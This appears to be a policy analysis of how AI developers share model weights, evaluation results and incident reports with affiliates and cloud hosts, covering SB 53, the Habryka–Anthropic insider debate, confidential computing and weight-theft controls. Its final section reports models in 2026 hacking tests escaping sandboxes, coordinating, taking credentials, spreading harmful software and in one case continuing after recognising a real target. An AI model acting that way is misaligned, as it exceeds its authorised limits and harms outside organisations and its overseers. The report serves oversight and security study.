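Incident records often contain users' conversations, so EU privacy law already covers many of them. For example, a woman in Lyon might tell Tarn's Irish subsidiary that its chatbot gave her dangerous advice about her medication. The record would include her name, her illness and everything she typed. Tarn would need a lawful way to send that record to India, such as binding corporate rules. Deleting her name might not remove this requirement, because her medical history and home town could still identify her.

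Tarn might not need the rules for other destinations. Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues list Japan among the countries the Commission had recognised by 2024, along with American companies in a data privacy scheme agreed between the EU and the United States. If Japan's recognition still held, Tarn could send the complaint to its Japanese subsidiary without special arrangements, though it would still have to follow the rest of the GDPR.

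A different set of rules applies when the data belongs to a customer outside the group. If a French hospital used Tarn's model to summarise patient records, Tarn would normally handle those records on the hospital's behalf. It would need what lawyers call processor rules to move them between its companies. The woman's complaint would come under controller rules, which cover data that the group uses for its own purposes. An incident at the hospital could involve both sets of rules.

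Test scores and model weights usually aren't personal data. A score of 62% on a set of virology questions doesn't identify anyone, and neither does a single weight. Models can repeat names and addresses from their training data, so privacy law may sometimes apply to weights. In most cases, though, Tarn would need a legal basis under privacy law to send the woman's complaint to India, but not to send the whole model there.

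### Whether a developer's duties reach its affiliates

AI safety laws do little to fill this gap because they mostly regulate the developer and not the group it belongs to. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines affiliates by control, either direct or through other companies, and includes their revenue in the test for which developers are large.

The duties fall on the "frontier developer", meaning whoever trained the model or began training it. Suppose a conglomerate owns both Tarn and a drug company, and the drug company starts using Tarn's unreleased model to design medicines. The drug company's sales could make Tarn a large developer with extra duties. But the drug company doesn't have to publish a safety framework or report incidents, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. Neither does the parent if it only uses the model.

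Tarn would still have duties, but they depend on whether the drug company counts as a third party, a term SB 53 doesn't define. If it does, giving it the model is normally deployment, and Tarn must publish a report with summaries of its risk assessments no later than the day it provides the model. If the drug company instead counts as part of Tarn's own operation, its work is internal use, and Tarn sends the state a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. A developer that wanted to keep a new model secret would prefer the second reading. It might even argue that the drug company is neither a third party nor internal, so that neither duty would cover the drug company's use of the model.

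SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers a Tarn employee who secretly copies the model for a friend at the drug company, but not a careless transfer that Tarn's managers have approved, because that transfer is authorised. The law therefore lets the developer decide which of its affiliates should have the weights.

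SB 53 also doesn't oblige the drug company to tell Tarn about an incident at the drug company, and Tarn's deadline for reporting the incident starts only when Tarn discovers it. If the drug company's staff spent a month investigating before telling Tarn, the state would hear about the incident at least a month after it happened, even though nobody had missed a deadline.

An affiliate that changes the model might acquire duties of its own. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training together with any later training that the developer applies to an earlier model. A drug company that retrained Tarn's model on chemistry could therefore arguably become a frontier developer. It could reply that it had used only a tiny part of the total computing power itself, and the law's wording doesn't clearly settle the point.

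Similar questions will probably arise under New York's RAISE Act. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice must tell organisations that use their models how to report incidents, according to Kodama and Chen. The drug company would then know whom to contact, but this requirement would not oblige it to report.

Tarn could close part of the gap by writing its transfer rules into its published safety framework, which would make them enforceable in California. But no authority would have approved the rules first, and the state couldn't use the framework to fine the parent company for ordering Tarn to ignore them.

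### What a group's rules could look like

The following example rules are for an invented corporate group. They borrow three elements from Article 47, namely a stated purpose, named recipients and a record that someone else can check.

| | Model weights | Evaluation results | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may receive them | Named affiliates that run the model on machines meeting the developer's security standard | Safety staff at affiliates that use the model; dangerous transcripts go only to named specialists | Safety and security staff at affiliates that use the model |
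| Purpose | Running one approved product; retraining or a new public test needs fresh approval | Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to release a product | Stopping, investigating and preventing incidents |
| Who approves | The developer's heads of safety and security, both in writing | The head of safety; a summary of known dangers always accompanies the weights | Nobody, for an urgent warning; the privacy officer, for users' conversations |
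| Log | Each copy, its location, who holds the key and when it was deleted | Each recipient and which version they received | Each recipient, the time of sending and what they did about it |
| If the affiliate is sold | The developer cancels the keys before the sale closes, and an outside firm checks that the copies are gone | The affiliate deletes the transcripts, and its staff remain bound by confidentiality | The affiliate keeps only what the law requires, and still gets warnings about any model it continues to use |

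Every company in the group, including the parent, would sign a contract to follow these rules. Affiliates would have to tell the developer about an incident within 24 hours, which would stop the drug company from delaying Tarn's report by a month. Once a year, an outside reviewer would pick 20 transfers at random from the log, check their approvals and look for copies missing from the log.

Under these rules, Tarn's engineers in Japan would have received a short warning with the model. The warning could have been that the model gives competent advice on growing a dangerous virus and that the filter must stay on, without including the advice itself. A few more people would know about the danger, and one of them might talk, but that risk seems smaller than the risk of an engineer switching off the filter because he thinks it only slows the service down.

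The approval step is the weakest part of the scheme. Tarn's head of safety can fairly easily refuse a request from the Japanese subsidiary, but refusing the parent company is harder because it can replace Tarn's management. A privacy regulator can reject a group's binding corporate rules even if the parent objects, but no AI regulator has that power over rules for sharing weights. A partial remedy would be to report every refusal that the parent overrules to the outside reviewer within a week, so that the parent could still overrule refusals but not secretly.

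Selling an affiliate is risky because the buyer may be a rival. Once the sale closes, the group's rules stop binding the company unless the contract provides otherwise. The developer should cancel the affiliate's keys before then, while the group still controls its staff and machines. Even then, the outside firm checking for copies can only look in the places it knows about, so a copy made secretly a year earlier may survive. If the buyer is paying partly for the model, the group should treat the deal as a new licence to an outsider and assess it from scratch.

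If the developer itself were sold, its new owner would immediately become an affiliate, and under loosely written rules all the owner's other companies might qualify for the weights too. Rules that name each approved recipient prevent this, because a new affiliate starts with no access.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

The best-known dispute over a shared approval rule concerns Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and ran OpenAI's models on its own machines, but the two partners were not affiliates, since neither controlled the other. They still agreed to decide some releases together, much as companies in a group might.

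Microsoft (2023) described the arrangement in a statement for the UK's AI safety summit. The two companies defined capability levels that would trigger a review by a joint Deployment Safety Board before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff recorded the risks they had found, what they had done about them, and attempts to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product. It said the joint process dated from 2021 and had covered GPT-4.

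By late 2022, Microsoft was testing a chatbot called Sydney in India. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reported that a user there had complained about its behaviour that November, months before Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that the Indian tests had used "earlier models".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different account in a June 2024 New York Times article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He said some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He said he had been told that Microsoft didn't get the joint board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after it heard that Bing was acting strangely. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had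 used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The reported confirmation doesn't establish whether anyone approved the test. Several people connected with OpenAI have said the board didn't approve it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, says chief executive Sam Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored", Madhyamam Online reported.

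These accounts agree on the main point, but they may not be independent, because former colleagues could have heard the story from the same people. Microsoft's statements are also hard to reconcile. In 2023 it said the joint board's process had existed since 2021 and had covered GPT-4, but in 2024 Shaw said a "predecessor" of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product. Both could be true if the board changed its name or form, but then it is unclear which body should have approved the Indian test.

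Limiting access to the weights wouldn't have prevented the problem. Only a few teams at Microsoft could see OpenAI's weights and code, according to a press account carried by the Lokmat Times. But a team can make a model available to the public without seeing its weights, so the illustrative rules above require approval for each new public test. They also require a log, which would have recorded which model was running in India in November 2022. An outside reviewer with access to that log could have quickly settled that question, which was still publicly disputed in 2024.

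The joint board was also in an awkward position. Both companies stood to gain from a successful launch, and if Kokotajlo is right, Microsoft suffered no penalty for skipping the review. OpenAI could have threatened to withhold its next model, but Microsoft was paying for much of the computing power OpenAI needed to build it.

Common ownership doesn't guarantee compliance either. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft's research group in Beijing once published an AI model without the safety test that company policy required. The researchers said they had "accidentally missed" that step. Microsoft could take the model down within hours because the researchers worked for it, whereas OpenAI couldn't give orders to Microsoft's Bing team. But anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep it.

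A publishing system that rejected any model without an approval number would probably have caught the mistake in Beijing, since the researchers weren't trying to avoid the test. In India such a system would have helped only if OpenAI, or someone else outside Microsoft, had controlled it.

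## Can a developer protect copies of its model on a cloud provider's machines?

A developer that rents machines depends on people who don't work for it. Halyard, the invented cloud provider, owns the building in Osaka, employs the guards and repairs the computers that run Tarn's model. Tarn can encrypt its files and watch its own accounts, but it can't easily tell what Halyard's staff do inside the data centre. In November 2025 this problem led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its security promises.

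### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. His reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. Model weights are at most as secure as the machines that hold them.
2. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights of its more dangerous models against most attackers, and it named corporate espionage teams among them.
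3. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run those models in many ordinary data centres.
4. A senior executive at any of the three could give an espionage team inside the company almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
5. A competent team with that access could copy the weights without much difficulty.

If all of this is right, Anthropic had promised protection that it couldn't deliver against its own hosts.

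The policy had one exception that might have covered them. Anthropic excluded about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks using flaws nobody else knows about. Google might seem to qualify because it has large security teams, but Habryka argued that people with physical access to a machine don't need a new kind of attack, and that a list broad enough to include Amazon and Google would have well over ten groups.

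He inferred the third step from the many regions in which the cloud companies offer Claude. That evidence is imperfect, because a region where customers can send requests does not necessarily hold the weights. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, confirmed that all three clouds offered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that both models needed the stronger protections.

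Habryka guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought the idea absurd because the theft would be a felony, executives would go to prison and the company would never fully recover. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks and for what he thought was a smaller reward.

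He also sketched a case in which theft might be profitable. In it, 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing Claude raises the chance of having it by ten percentage points, and the chance of detection is 10%. Before counting the risk of detection, the theft would add about 3% to the company's expected value, so it would be profitable as long as getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its value. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which would presumably be the first concern of the executives giving the order.

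However, the likelihood of a theft doesn't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise, because Anthropic had listed kinds of attacker without limiting the list to those with a strong motive. A cloud company that builds its own models also has more use for Claude's weights than most corporate spies would.

### Whether a host's staff are insiders

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. He couldn't discuss particular partnerships. He later pointed Habryka to the May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from Anthropic's security standard.

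Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave the same reason for calling the attack out of scope. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was no more capable than it was then.

Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an insider. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defined a sophisticated insider as an insider who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, but Anthropic hadn't fully defined "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's employees and perhaps its contractors. Karnofsky thought it could include people at partner companies, and he cited a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency that seemed to support him.

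Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but he estimated that it would cover 2,000 to 3,000 under Karnofsky's reading. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights.

Habryka pointed out that the policy referred to access to systems, not to weights. A Halyard technician who replaces broken parts can reach a system that processes Tarn's weights, but she doesn't have permission to read them. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with permission to access the weights, and that he didn't know why Anthropic had worded the rule differently.

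His clarification means the technician is again among the people Anthropic had promised to guard against. Karnofsky guessed that someone in her position would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, though he wasn't confident. Habryka thought it would be fairly easy if an executive helped. By the end they disagreed mostly about how hard it is to copy weights from a machine you have physical access to, and neither could publicly show the other that he was right.

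Anthropic's explanation of the May 2025 change favours Habryka's reading. It refers to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", which would be an odd way to describe the staff of three of the world's largest companies. Anthropic does sometimes use "insiders" more broadly, as in "employees and other insiders". But few readers who saw corporate espionage teams on a list of threats would have guessed that Anthropic meant to exclude the companies holding the weights.

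Karnofsky had a sensible reason for leaving them out. At that level of capability, he was mainly worried about terrorists using a model to make weapons, and a theft by Google would do little to help a terrorist. Habryka agreed the choice was reasonable and asked Anthropic to state it plainly.

Another participant noted that criminals often break in by taking over the account of someone who already has access, so a promise to stop organised criminals is worth less than it appears if Anthropic's exclusion covers a large share of its technical staff.

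Habryka said he cared less about Anthropic's security than about whether its policy meant anything. He wasn't even sure that good security was good for the world, because a company whose rivals can steal its model has less reason to spend $100 billion on training one. A government could also examine a stolen copy for dangers that the developer was hiding, though he called this a terrible substitute for auditing. His reasoning assumes that the thieves would be governments and rival companies, but some might be criminals.

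### What Anthropic has promised since

Karnofsky said he would press for clearer text in the next version of the policy. Anthropic removed the list of attackers from that version, which appeared in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones and leaves the details to its risk reports.

The February risk report describes those protections, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. They aim to stop most attackers who don't work for a state, still including corporate spies. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically, the ten or so best-resourced non-state groups, and sophisticated insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider almost exactly as it did in 2025, so in February, as in November, a reader could still ask whether a host's technicians counted.

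Anthropic's August 2026 report kept nearly the same scope, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the 186-page document by the security blog ai.rud.is. The scope includes criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies but excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers it excluded.

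In the same report, Anthropic gave reasons to expect protection to become harder, including the spread of its models to new machines at providers whose security varies in quality. This doesn't contradict Clinton, because a developer can apply one standard everywhere and still get different results from different hosts. It also supports Habryka's first premise, that the host's security limits the developer's.

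Workers at Anthropic's suppliers have misused their access at least once. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including one it hadn't generally released, which they could access for about two weeks. They used the models but did not gain access to the weights.

### Controls on access and copying

The February report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights. Five of them cover most of the ways a copy could leave:

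- Two-party approval means that a second employee must agree before anyone gets access to the weights, so a thief who takes over one person's account isn't finished.
- Limits on outgoing data cap the speed at which files can leave a sensitive system.
- A software allowlist lets only approved programs run on employees' devices, which blocks most malicious software however it arrives.
- Storage restrictions stop anyone from saving the weights to a place outside the protected area.
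- Central logging gathers records from across the company and raises an alarm when it detects unusual activity.

The other five make stolen passwords less useful. Anthropic requires hardware security keys and company-approved devices, makes users of the most powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, separates its networks, and rejects sensitive commands from unfamiliar locations. A criminal with a Tarn engineer's password would also need her security key, her laptop, and a colleague willing to approve the request.

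Anthropic introduced several of these controls in May 2025 and warned that the initial version would almost certainly have faults. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger effort that the company began in April 2026. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. About 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. By then Anthropic was also worried that its own models might break out of its systems.

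Limits on the rate of outgoing data work because model weights are so large that copying them slowly takes months, and a theft that takes months is far more likely to be detected than one that takes days. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Copying that much takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. A two-terabyte model would take twice as long.

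A model's answers are far smaller than its weights, so a slow connection can still carry many of them. A 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes, and a 1-megabit connection could send around 20 of them every second. However, the developer sometimes has to move the whole weights file to a new data centre quickly. It needs a fast route to do this, and using that route needs the strictest approval.

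These calculations don't apply to someone with physical access to the machine, because the limit only slows data on the network and that person may be able to take the data out another way. The host may also run the equipment that enforces the limit. Most of the ten controls have the same weakness, because they govern Anthropic's own staff, devices and accounts. For example, requiring two Tarn employees to approve each request doesn't stop a Halyard employee who can get the data without making a request.

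Outsiders also can't judge how well the controls work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls in its August report but removed the caveats from the public version, without showing which six had them.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to solve the problem that those controls leave, by making the host's machine hide the weights from the host. If Tarn used it in Osaka, the process would go roughly like this:

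1. Tarn encrypts the weights before sending them to Halyard and keeps the key on a server of its own.
2. Halyard's machine starts up, and a protected part of the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing even one line of that software would change the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that its manufacturer built into it, then sends the result to Tarn's server.
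4. Tarn's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprint with those of the programs Tarn has approved.
5. If both match, the server sends the key in a form that only the protected part of that machine can open.
6. The machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests. Anything it writes to ordinary memory is encrypted, so an administrator who looks there sees meaningless data.

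Engineers call the third and fourth steps remote attestation. Halyard can still switch the machine off. But if Halyard installs a program that copies the weights, the fingerprint changes and Tarn's server does not release the key.

An approved program with a flaw could still leak the weights, because a fingerprint proves which program is running but not that it is safe. Every component that handles decrypted weights also has to be inside the protected area. A large model runs across many chips, so the connections between them need protection too.

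Physical access is still a problem even here. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from protected environments made by Intel and AMD. Neither company promises that its products will stop this kind of physical attack. Habryka described a similar situation, although the thieves he imagined would also have to avoid being noticed by colleagues or caught on camera.

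Habryka also drew on the design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, arguing that data centres hadn't yet adopted most of its recommendations. He took its publication as a sign that Anthropic's hosts fell short of them. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since a company might publish such a design to persuade the rest of the industry to adopt it.

One participant in the discussion with Habryka argued that physical access to a machine doesn't necessarily give a cloud provider access to the data on it. The participant cited Amazon's Nitro System, a set of chips and software that separates customers' work from Amazon's administrators. Nitro has no master account that lets an employee read a customer's data, even during repairs. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims.

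This is good evidence that Nitro would stop the bribed administrator in the story of Tarn and Halyard. It is weaker evidence that Nitro would protect the weights in Habryka's scenario, where the cloud company itself wants them. Amazon designs Nitro and writes its software, so executives who had decided to steal from a customer might be able to order a change that disables the protection. They would need many engineers to cooperate, and one of them might expose the theft. A developer can depend less on the host's honesty by using protected chips from a separate manufacturer, or by having an outside laboratory check each new version of the host's software before Tarn's server accepts its fingerprint.

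### RAND's five security levels

The RAND study of weight security ranks defences by the attackers they can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
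| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to stop most of the outside attackers in level 3, but not the insiders who can do the most damage. That would put the protections slightly below level 3 even if they worked as intended, which is consistent with what the Financial Times reported.

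A cloud provider's espionage team is hard to place in the table. Its budget might be no larger than a criminal gang's, but it would start inside the building, while an outside attacker might spend most of a year trying to get in. A developer could reach level 3 against every other attacker and still be exposed to its cloud provider.

RAND recommends confidential computing as one of several measures, but it isn't enough on its own to bring a system up to any of RAND's security levels. It would help most against administrators and against intruders who have taken over an administrator's account. Attackers at levels 4 and 5 may be able to tamper with the chips or with the companies that supply them. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 security was not yet achievable.

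Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 security for the whole industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. It adds that, for models that automate research, companies under a credible common safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all joined such a regime, a developer could openly leave them out of its list of attackers. That would resolve the argument about insiders, provided somebody checked whether the members followed the rules.

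### What a hosting contract could require

A contract can make a theft easier to detect and more expensive for the host, though it can't stop a determined thief. Tarn might ask Halyard to accept these terms.

| Term | What the contract would require | How Tarn could check |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted locations | Halyard runs the weights only in named data centres and asks before moving them | Tarn's server gives keys only to machines registered at those sites |
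| Access records | Halyard records everyone who enters the room or administers the machines | A third party holds a copy that Halyard can't edit |
| Incident notice | Each company tells the other within 24 hours of a suspected breach | The companies rehearse it twice a year |
| Deletion | Halyard destroys stored copies when the service ends, and any disk that fails before then | Tarn cancels the keys and gets a certificate for each destroyed disk |
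| Inspection | An outside firm may arrive at short notice and open machines of its choice | The firm reports to both companies |

Tarn and Halyard must each have a duty to notify the other. Tarn needs to know if someone breaks into Halyard's data centre, and Halyard needs to know if Tarn's model has tried to escape from a test, because a neighbouring machine may hold a hospital's records.

Location is hard to verify because attestation identifies a chip but doesn't show where it is. Habryka argued that even if Anthropic had a host's camera footage and entry records, it would have little means of confirming that they covered the right machines. An inspector could do much to confirm this by picking machines at random and comparing their serial numbers with Tarn's register, but only for the day of the visit.

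A cloud provider would also resist inspection more than any other contract term, because it has thousands of customers and can't let each of them open its machines. A group of customers could choose one inspector for all of them to share and pay for. The developer's bargaining position also matters. Anthropic, for example, could threaten to leave Amazon, but its spending commitments would make leaving expensive.

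Some public terms cover part of this. Amazon promises in its standard service terms that its staff have no technical means of reading or copying a customer's content on machines that use Nitro. A customer could sue if that proved false, but would first have to discover the breach. The promise covers access and barely addresses whether a customer can inspect the building.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. The current version has no equivalent clause.

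Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep a register of every device and location that stores unpublished weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and restrict physical access to data centres. The Code also lists confidential computing, where appropriate, and lets companies substitute other measures that meet the same security objectives. A developer can't take all of these measures without its cloud provider's help, so the Code in effect requires it to negotiate some of the terms in the table.

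Stricter hosting already exists for customers who will pay for it. Anthropic provides special versions of Claude on the secret and top-secret clouds that Amazon runs for the US government. Everyone who uses them must hold a security clearance and work from an approved network. One safety drawback is that, as of February 2026, Anthropic didn't monitor how people used those models.

### Government rules on where weights may be stored

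A government can also restrict where a developer may send its weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Department of Commerce issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first US rule specifically controlling the export of model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Published weights were exempt.

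The rule was less strict for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. Japan was one of the 18, so Tarn could probably have sent its model to Osaka without applying for a licence, if it met the conditions. The rule also set security standards for foreign data centre operators that wanted to buy large numbers of advanced American chips.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw and replace the rule, and told officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries in the less favoured group.

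Supporters of such a rule can point out that a company choosing a data centre has commercial reasons to go where power is cheap and customers are close. The company may give too little thought to the chance that a local government will seize the machines or pressure the staff. Under a licensing rule, someone else has to consider that danger before the weights leave.

But location is only part of the problem. An American data centre owned by a direct competitor would have satisfied the 2025 rule, yet it is the kind of place that worried Habryka. A rule about storage could instead be based on who can access the machines and what evidence the host gives the developer, though officials would find that much harder to check than an address.

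### Identity checks on cloud customers

Some proposals would have the cloud provider check its customers, rather than the other way around. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that providers verify who their largest AI customers are, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. They based the idea on banking, where a bank must know whose money it is handling.

The US Department of Commerce proposed a narrower version in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from a separate order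 that Trump had signed in 2021, at the end of his first term.

Checks of this kind would do little to catch someone running a stolen model. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for months, but a single copy can run on a few machines. A thief could rent those under a false company name and look like any other small customer. Identity checks would make this harder, but the rental would fall below a reporting threshold set for large training runs.

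A provider can still make such reports when confidential computing prevents it from seeing what its customers run, because it can count chips and hours. If a customer rented 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, the chips would together reach 10^26 calculations in about 29 days. Without reading any weights, the provider could report that the customer had probably crossed the threshold, though it couldn't be sure whether the customer was training one model or running several finished ones.

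Those figures are sensitive when the provider also builds models. Google's cloud staff could use Anthropic's rentals to estimate the size of Anthropic's next model and roughly when it will finish training. A law requiring the report should therefore also forbid the provider from passing the figures to its own research teams.

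## Did shared incident reports change what other developers did in 2026?

People who want developers to share incident reports assume that other developers will act on them. Events in the summer of 2026 can be used to test this assumption. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within nine weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each confirmed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. The dates make it fairly clear who learned what from whom, although Meta and Google disclosed much less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

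### From one break-in to four developers

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to contact each other and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

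Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity in their systems. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of them during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers.

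Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents by the following day. All three happened in tests run with Irregular, a security company. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open by mistake, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

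The models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords from one company, reached several hundred rows of its live data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where 15 real computers ran it within about an hour. It considered whether it was on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was not. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

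Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had got into a real website from the same testing environment. OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August, along with a separate case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had found 19 occasions when models exceeded a test's limits, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving another developer's. Anthropic has since confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's testing.

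The next day, Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had hacked another company, Reuters (2026) reported. People familiar with the matter told The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had changed that company's internal systems. Google was the last to disclose, confirming on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

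### How long each step took

The table gives the known dates, with the number of days since the event in brackets. Where only the month of an event is known, the brackets give a range of days, counted from the last and first days of that month. The table also includes an Australian case in which an OpenAI agent got into a government Medicare portal.

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure by the developer |
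|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | Date unclear | 10 September (84) | Date unclear |
| OpenAI: Irregular's test | Date unclear | 29 July | Date unclear | 4 August |
| OpenAI: AISI's test | From 25 July | 3 August (9) | Date unclear | 4 August (10) |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April for the earliest | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July, two of the three (88–117) | 30 July (91–120) |
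| Meta: one company | Date unclear | Late July, from Irregular | Date unclear | 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | Date unclear | 18 September (110–140) |

Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations by the end of April, but nearly all the delay in reporting this came before anyone at the company knew. It published its report six days after finding out. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the activity either. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, expressing surprise that the developers took so long to detect such behaviour and didn't monitor the tests as they happened.

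Ordinary checks missed the incidents partly because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic watched some of its riskiest tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the software would still have had to detect the incident. A full search becomes worthwhile only when someone has a reason to suspect an incident.

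If Google learned of the breaches from Irregular by 31 July, it waited at least 49 days to confirm them, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it didn't need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model had stopped in all three cases, and Google made sure that the companies knew. This is a reasonable defence as far as the three companies are concerned, but the model had still entered their systems, and other developers would have liked to know what made it stop.

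OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face case was only one day, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could have kept secret only its own part in it. There was no such announcement in the Medicare case. OpenAI's agent got into the Australian portal 33 days before OpenAI went public about Hugging Face, and the government did not know until 51 days after that. In a 28 July update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was finding a small number of cases in which its models had used other people's accounts, and that it would keep notifying the services concerned. It is unclear whether OpenAI had found the Medicare access by then. If it had, most of the delay was a choice; otherwise, its search was much slower than Anthropic's.

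### What OpenAI's announcement set off

Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search, and the timing supports this. Anthropic started two days after the announcement and looked for what OpenAI had described, a model reaching the internet from a test that should have been isolated. Companies like to present their investigations as responsible, but Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to credit a competitor.

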